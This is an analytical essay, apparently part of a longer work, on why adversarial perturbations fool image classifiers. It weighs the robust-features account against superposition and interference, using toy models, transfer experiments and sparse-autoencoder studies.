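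The results fit the distinction between robust and non-robust features. Adversarial training discourages a network from using features that small changes can reverse. An attacker then has to alter the remaining features to fool the network, and people use many of those too. The experiment shows that a limited change can contain strong evidence for another animal, but the results with the standard ResNet-50 suggest that the perturbations that fool standard networks contain little that people can use.

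### What a small shift in people can prove

A shift from 50% to 52% is reliable if enough people take part, and with good controls it rules out some explanations. A fault peculiar to one network can't influence people in the direction the network predicts, because they don't share its weights, so part of the perturbation must be a pattern that affects both people and the network.

The part of a perturbation that also influences people may have little to do with the network's error. Suppose a perturbation raises a network's logit for "cat" by 10, of which 0.5 comes from patterns that people also respond to. People's judgments would really shift toward "cat", but the network would probably have answered "cat" without the shared patterns. The human experiments test whether such patterns exist, but they provide little evidence about how much the patterns contribute to the network's answer.

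The shifts in people's judgements can't be taken as typical of all adversarial examples, because of how researchers made the images. Elsayed, Veerabadran and their colleagues optimised perturbations against several networks together, which favours patterns that networks share. Nakkiran's results indicate that an attacker who targets only one network, and avoids fooling others, can find perturbations without such patterns.

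A shift in people's choices toward "cat" also doesn't mean that they see a cat. Participants in Veerabadran's study made relatively few errors when they classified single perturbed pictures, even when the perturbations were largest. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one, but a classifier has only one set of labels for both judgements.

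Finding no shift would not prove that a perturbation is a bug, either. In the example with two measurements, the second was the better evidence, but a person who couldn't see differences of 0.1 couldn't use it. Whether a pattern is evidence for a cat depends on how often it occurs with cats, which researchers can test by training new networks on it.

Researchers could learn more by combining the two kinds of experiment than from either alone. They could show people pairs of pictures with standard perturbations and pairs with Nakkiran's, matched for size and visibility. If only the standard perturbations shifted people's choices towards the target, the patterns that transfer between networks would probably be the same ones that influence people.

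## Interference between overlapping features

The dispute over features and bugs is about what a perturbation contains, and it doesn't explain how a network turns small changes all over an image into a large change in one class score. One proposed explanation is that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions of unrelated features have to overlap. A little extra activity in many features can then add up to strong apparent evidence for one class, such as "cat".

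### How features share dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all perpendicular to each other. A network uses superposition when it represents more than d features in that space and can still recover roughly how active each one is. Stevinson and colleagues point out that classifiers often have to do this. ResNet-18, for example, computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from a vector with 512 entries.

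Features can share space in a network because most of them are inactive on any given picture. Suppose a network uses one number for both "snow" and "desert", with positive values for snow and negative values for desert. It can read each feature by treating values with the wrong sign as zero. This goes wrong only when both features are active. With snow at 0.8 and desert at 0.6, the number is 0.2, so the network registers a little snow and no desert. Researchers call two features that point in opposite directions antipodal.

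The general case follows from the formula for features as directions. Let h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ, where every direction vᵢ has length 1. To read feature j, the network takes the dot product of h with vⱼ. Since vⱼ · vⱼ = 1, the result is

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The first term is the feature's own activation. The sum is the interference from the other features, each of which contributes its activation multiplied by its overlap with vⱼ.

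For example, suppose the "cat" direction overlaps with many others by 0.05 or −0.05. An ordinary picture strongly activates ten of those features, at 1.0 each. Their contributions have mixed signs and typically add up to about √10 × 0.05 = 0.16. The network can learn to ignore readouts below 0.2, so this does no harm. An attacker instead picks 200 features with a positive overlap and raises each by only 0.05:

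200 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.5

None of the 200 features changes much, but the readout for "cat" rises far above the threshold. Gorton and Lewis note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that an attacker can repeat this at every layer, because the false activations in one layer are inputs to the next.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already explained how a large number of tiny changes can add up in a nearly linear network. Superposition adds a reason why the score for "cat" should depend on so many properties unrelated to cats.

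### Which inputs an attack changes

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the best attack for a small linear network. Each input x lists amounts of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network compresses the input to m numbers and computes the class scores from those:

h = W_e x

z = W_d h

Input i moves h in the direction of column vᵢ of W_e, and the network measures class c along the direction of row w_c of W_d. If m is smaller than k, these directions can't all be perpendicular.

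An attacker wants to change the answer from class s to class t with a perturbation δ of limited length. The perturbation changes the gap between the two scores by

(w_t − w_s) · W_e δ = Σᵢ δᵢ [vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)]

For a given length of δ, the sum is largest when each δᵢ is proportional to the number it multiplies:

δᵢ ∝ vᵢ · (w_t − w_s)

The best attack therefore changes every input whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, even if that input is evidence for neither class.

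Stevinson and colleagues illustrate this with two models that each fit three classes, here called cat, dog and truck, into two dimensions. In both models, the direction for cat is (1, 0) and the direction for dog is (0, 1), and each class has the same direction for writing and reading. Only the direction for truck differs between the models. The table shows the best attack from cat to dog.

| | Model A | Model B |
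|---|---|---|
| Truck direction | (1, 1)/√2 | (1, −1)/√2 |
| Weight on cat evidence | −1 | −1 |
| Weight on dog evidence | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on truck evidence | 0 | −√2 |
| Change in the gap for an attack of length ε | 1.41ε | 2ε |

The weight on truck evidence is the dot product of the truck's direction with dog minus cat, (−1, 1). The two terms of this product cancel in model A but add up in model B. This makes truck evidence the most effective input to change in model B, even though the attack targets only the gap between the dog and cat scores. With the same budget, an attacker can move that gap 41% further in model B than in model A.

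An attack that changes the answer from dog to cat reverses the signs. Suppose an input has 0.45 units of cat evidence, 0.50 of dog and none of truck. Model B gives cat a score of 0.45 and dog 0.50, and answers "dog". Adding 0.10 units of truck evidence changes the scores to 0.52 for cat, 0.43 for dog and 0.06 for truck. The model now answers "cat", although the input still has more dog evidence. In model A, the same change raises the cat and dog scores equally. Model A has a different weakness. Its truck direction lies between the other two, so it would answer "truck" for this input even without an attack.

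Both models have the same rank, meaning they use the same number of independent dimensions. Earlier work had linked low rank to adversarial vulnerability. The example shows that the most effective attack depends on how the features share the available dimensions as well as on rank.

### Evidence from toy models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues suggested a connection between superposition and adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They studied small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. Such a network represents more features when each one is inactive more of the time. Vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. But the researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there were already convincing explanations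 that did not involve it.

Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, and offer four lines of evidence. The first is an argument that superposition could explain much of what researchers know about these examples. For instance, perturbations would look like noise because they act on many features that share only their overlap with the target. The other three are experiments, two with toy models and one with ResNet18.

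Their toy models had 100 features and 20 hidden units:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. A represented feature has a direction of length about 1 in W, and an ignored one has a length near 0. The sum of the squared lengths therefore counts the represented features, and the amount of superposition is

features per dimension = ‖W‖² / number of hidden units

A model that represents 60 features in 20 dimensions has 3 features per dimension. Calculating this ratio requires knowing the true features, which is possible only in a toy model.

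In the first experiment, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data of different sparsity and measured how far a small perturbation could raise the reconstruction error. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where features formed antipodal pairs. Changing the sparsity also changed the test inputs, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the models with more superposition look more robust.

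In the second experiment, they trained the same kind of model on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These models had fewer features per dimension at the same sparsity, so training for robustness also reduced superposition. In one pair they compared closely, average interference was twice as high in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Robust models were also often less vulnerable than expected from their superposition scores. As in the truck example, the features' arrangement seems to matter as well as their number.

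No one can count the true features of ResNet18, so in their last experiment Gorton and Lewis measured the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. SAEs should reconstruct activations less accurately when more features overlap in them. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, and Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Robust training may instead make activations vary along fewer directions. That would make them easier to reconstruct, but representing the same features with fewer directions would increase their overlap.

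Gorton and Lewis counted how many SAE features were active on clean and attacked images. In the last stage of ResNet18, a PGD attack raised the average from 126 to 351, as we would expect if attacks activate many interfering features. But a one-step attack raised it only to 128. The increase might also occur because an SAE trained on ordinary images needs more features to reconstruct unfamiliar activations, whatever caused them. The ResNet18 experiments show that training for robustness changes the network's features, but they can't show that superposition made the network vulnerable, because Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition directly in a real network.

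### Changing the amount of overlap

Stevinson and colleagues controlled overlap in their artificial task by choosing the number of classes and dimensions. They first compared PGD attacks with the predicted best attack. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, the similarity was about zero.

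This match is weak evidence of interference, because PGD follows the gradient, and in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two scores is exactly the predicted attack, whether or not any features overlap. The match does confirm that the attacks mostly move the input from one class towards one other. Attack methods that don't calculate gradients are a more independent check, and with 90 classes they matched the prediction less closely (0.79 for a method that estimates the gradient by trial and 0.55 for one that doesn't use the gradient).

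The experiments that removed superposition are stronger evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any of the sizes tested. A perturbation could change the answer only by changing which class had the most evidence, so the new answer was correct. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, and attacks between other classes then left its inputs unchanged.

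The table shows accuracy after an attack of fixed size as they increased the number of classes.

| Size of bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The errors at one class per dimension may be ordinary mistakes, or cases where the perturbation changed the correct class. Adding classes can make a task harder even without more overlap, but compression also lowers accuracy on its own. The network kept an accuracy of 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions, but only 31.0% with six classes in two dimensions.

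### Why attacks transfer

The formula for the best attack contains only dot products between directions. Rotating all of a network's directions together leaves the dot products unchanged, so two networks that differ only by such a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues used this to explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another.

Researchers trained networks from different random starting points on three kinds of data: inputs that were independent across classes, inputs that came in pairs that were active together, and inputs whose classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active at the same time. With six classes in two dimensions, the similarity between the arrangements that different networks learned was 0.18 for independent inputs, 0.47 for pairs and 0.92 for the ring. Attacks transferred between networks 5%, 33% and 98% of the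 time, respectively.

Features that often occur together interfere more often, so training favours arrangements that keep this interference small. If the data contain many features that occur together, few arrangements work well, and separate networks end up with similar ones. When the inputs are independent, a network can use almost any arrangement, so a perturbation whose effects add up in one network may cancel out in another.

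This suggests a way to reconcile the two kinds of perturbation in the dispute over features and bugs. Standard perturbations may depend on overlaps that many networks share. Nakkiran's perturbations rarely fool networks other than the one they were made for, so they may depend on overlaps specific to that network. Researchers could test this by comparing both kinds with the attack predicted for each network.

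### The same test in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next trained vision transformers on photographs, with a bottleneck of m dimensions just before the class scores. For each successful attack they calculated two lists of numbers, with one entry per class:

input profile: g_c · δ

latent profile: w_c · (w_t − w_s)

Here g_c is the gradient of class c's score with respect to the pixels. The input profile estimates how much the perturbation δ raises or lowers each score, and the latent profile gives the changes predicted from the overlaps between class directions. In one attack that made the network classify a truck as a car, the perturbation also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship". The researchers left out the original and target classes, whose scores have to change for the attack to work, and calculated the correlation between the two profiles.

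The table shows results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. "Overlap" is the average absolute cosine similarity between class directions. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. "Corrupted" images had ordinary damage such as blur, noise or simulated weather.

| Dimensions | Overlap | Correlation of profiles | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Accuracy, attacked |
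|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation was highest in the narrowest bottleneck and fell as the bottleneck widened. The same happened with three other image collections and two other architectures. Without a bottleneck, stronger weight decay (a standard penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions that the activations mainly used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

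Part of this trend would occur even if attacks didn't exploit interference. The class scores are linear in the bottleneck's output, so each profile is a projection of one direction onto the same class vectors. In two dimensions, two directions are often similar by chance. If the class vectors were evenly spread and the attack only had to move h into the half of the plane that favours the target, the expected correlation would be roughly 0.64. The observed correlation of 0.89 is clearly higher, but comparing it with zero instead of 0.64 exaggerates the result. In more dimensions, the correlation expected by chance is lower.

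The accuracies are a more serious problem for the idea that superposition is the main cause. Widening the bottleneck from two to ten dimensions cut the overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, close to the 10% that guessing would give. As a share of clean accuracy, it fell from 20% to 15%. In the artificial task, by contrast, removing the overlap removed the vulnerability.

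Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to answer another objection, that a narrow bottleneck makes a network worse at everything. Accuracy on corrupted images was always about 86% of clean accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack was low at every width. They reasonably conclude that vulnerability isn't a general effect of reduced capacity, but the same figures suggest that overlap between class directions isn't the main influence on a classifier's robustness.

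The larger claim has two possible defenses. The attack may have been so strong that every network performed about as badly as it could, in which case weaker attacks might reveal a benefit from the wider bottleneck. Features may also overlap in earlier layers, which the bottleneck doesn't control. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, and expect attacks to use whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. Superposition isn't necessary, since a classifier with two measurements and one score, like the earlier one for cats and dogs, can be vulnerable if it relies on the smaller measurement.

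### Whether robust training always reduces superposition

If overlap makes networks vulnerable, training for robustness might be expected to reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a measure that doesn't require knowing the true features. They trained an SAE on a layer's activations and calculated each SAE feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. The number of effective features is then

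F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

and the amount of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. If four features each have a share of 25%, F is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is only 1.2, because the rare ones hardly count. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true values.

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training could raise or lower the number of effective features. The number rose to as much as double on tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while late layers gained up to four times as many. The researchers suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while one without spare capacity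 has to drop some.

This rules out the prediction that robustness always comes with less superposition, but superposition could still cause vulnerability, because a network may become robust in other ways. F also measures how evenly activity is spread across SAE features, not how much their directions overlap. A network could represent more features and arrange them to interfere less in the combinations an attacker can produce. The researchers also warn that F depends on the quality of the SAE, so it is better for comparing networks than for counting their features.

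Bereska and colleagues' results may be compatible with those for ResNet18 from Gorton and Lewis, who used networks trained on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, ImageNet is a much harder task, and Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to reduce the number of features in networks trained on it. The two studies also used different measures, so comparing their results directly would require applying both measures to the same networks.

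Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that the number falls, in the cases where it does, because adversarial training discards non-robust features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. Elimadi used toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, like those of Gorton and Lewis. The main experiment multiplied the values of 30 "robust" features by 6.0 and those of 70 "non-robust" features by 0.2. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity. Ordinary models kept all 100 at the two highest levels.

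The result is clear, but the experiment's design made it likely. An attack could be as large as 10% of the average input length, or about 0.95 at the highest sparsity by my estimate from the published settings. A non-robust feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can change it by almost five times its largest value, and a model loses little by ignoring it. These features are also non-robust only in being weak. Ilyas and colleagues require a non-robust feature to be useful for predicting a label, but the toy model reconstructs its inputs and has no classes.

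Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had interfered more than the remaining ones. That finding is hard to interpret because the published formula compares pairs of hidden units instead of pairs of features. The account could still be right for networks with little spare capacity, but it doesn't explain why other networks gain features.

### What attacks do inside a network

If an attack moves h exactly along w_t − w_s, and the two class directions have the same length, the target's score rises by as much as the original class's score falls. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured these two effects for different parts of an image. They divided each attacked image into regions of 13 × 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one region at a time and recorded how far the true label's logit rose (d₀) and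 the target's fell (d_t). They then calculated

r = log₂(d_t / d₀)

A region is called promotion-dominated if r is above 1, which means the perturbation there affects the target at least twice as much as the true label. It is called suppression-dominated if r is below −1, and balanced if r is in between.

In a perturbed picture of a Japanese spaniel that a network classified as a bullfrog, the perturbation on the dog's face mainly lowered the spaniel score. Other parts of the perturbation mainly raised the bullfrog score, and these were in areas that a heat map marked as the network's evidence for a bullfrog. In a picture of a badger that was classified as a computer, most regions of the perturbation mainly raised the computer score. The simple geometry of the last layer therefore doesn't explain by itself where these effects occur in an image. Their location also depends on what each group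 of pixels can change in earlier layers.

"Suppression" here means only that the original class's score fell. The spaniel features may have weakened, or they may have stayed active while other features offset them. Xu and colleagues measured logits in this test, which can't distinguish between these explanations. They also looked at hidden units and report that a unit's sensitivity to attack is closely connected with how well it matches a concept people can recognise.

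An SAE could show which internal features an attack changes. In an exploratory appendix, Stevinson and colleagues used SAEs with 49,152 features per layer to compare 10,000 clean images with successfully attacked versions in a CLIP encoder. The SAEs had been trained on ordinary images, so the researchers first checked whether they worked on attacked ones. They replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured the whole model's accuracy.

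| Images | Without SAE | Layer 2 | Layer 5 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise added | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

The values without an SAE are 100% and 0% because the test used only images that the model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. In the three earlier layers, nearly all attacks still worked after reconstruction, so the SAE's features preserve whatever causes the error. In layer 11, reconstruction undid 11% of the attacks but also caused errors on 14% of the clean images, which makes differences between clean and attacked images harder to interpret in that layer.

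The researchers then compared how many features were active, how strongly, and how many the clean and attacked versions shared, with random noise as a control. They present this as a feasibility test, not as findings. Even a clear difference in these measures wouldn't demonstrate interference, because an attack that added real evidence for a cat would also activate new features. A more direct test would be to find the features that an attack activated, remove those unrelated to the target class, and check whether the target's logit fell.

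### Neither selection nor addition

Interference needs its own term in the formula for a reading's logit:

z_r = g_r e_r + Σᵢ aᵢ (w_r · vᵢ) + b_r

The sum covers features that are active in the image but are not evidence for r. Under selection, a reading gains nothing if the image has no evidence for it, whereas model B answered "cat" because of evidence for a truck. Under addition, the extra amount is the same for every picture, whereas the effect of the truck evidence grows with its strength and disappears when that evidence is removed.

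Interference therefore has something in common with both selection and addition but fits neither as that formula defines them. The image supplies the activity, and the weights supply an unjustified link from that activity to the reading. Interference would count as addition under the looser definition, which covers any contribution that doesn't depend on evidence for the reading, as would the accidental faults that researchers call bugs. But an experimenter who looked for a constant shift across pictures would miss it.

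On ordinary pictures, the sum should usually be small because few features are active and their contributions partly cancel. A duck-rabbit drawing wasn't made by searching for features that add up in one particular network, so interference is a less likely explanation for its second reading than for an adversarial error. Interference could still make a rabbit probe respond weakly to a duck.

It is hard to tell which overlaps in a real image classifier are unjustified. Stevinson and colleagues found that classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions, and that separately trained networks had much the same pattern of overlaps. Some of that overlap may come from shared features such as fur. If fur raises the score for "cat", the network is using real but incomplete evidence, and an attacker who adds traces of fur is adding some of that evidence. This would fit the account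 of useful but non-robust features better than the interference account.

The artificial task avoids this problem because its rule makes truck evidence irrelevant to the choice between cat and dog. For photographs, researchers would have to check whether the features an attack activates predict the target class in unaltered images. Predictive features are weak evidence for the target, but any others can affect its score only through interference or some other fault in the network.
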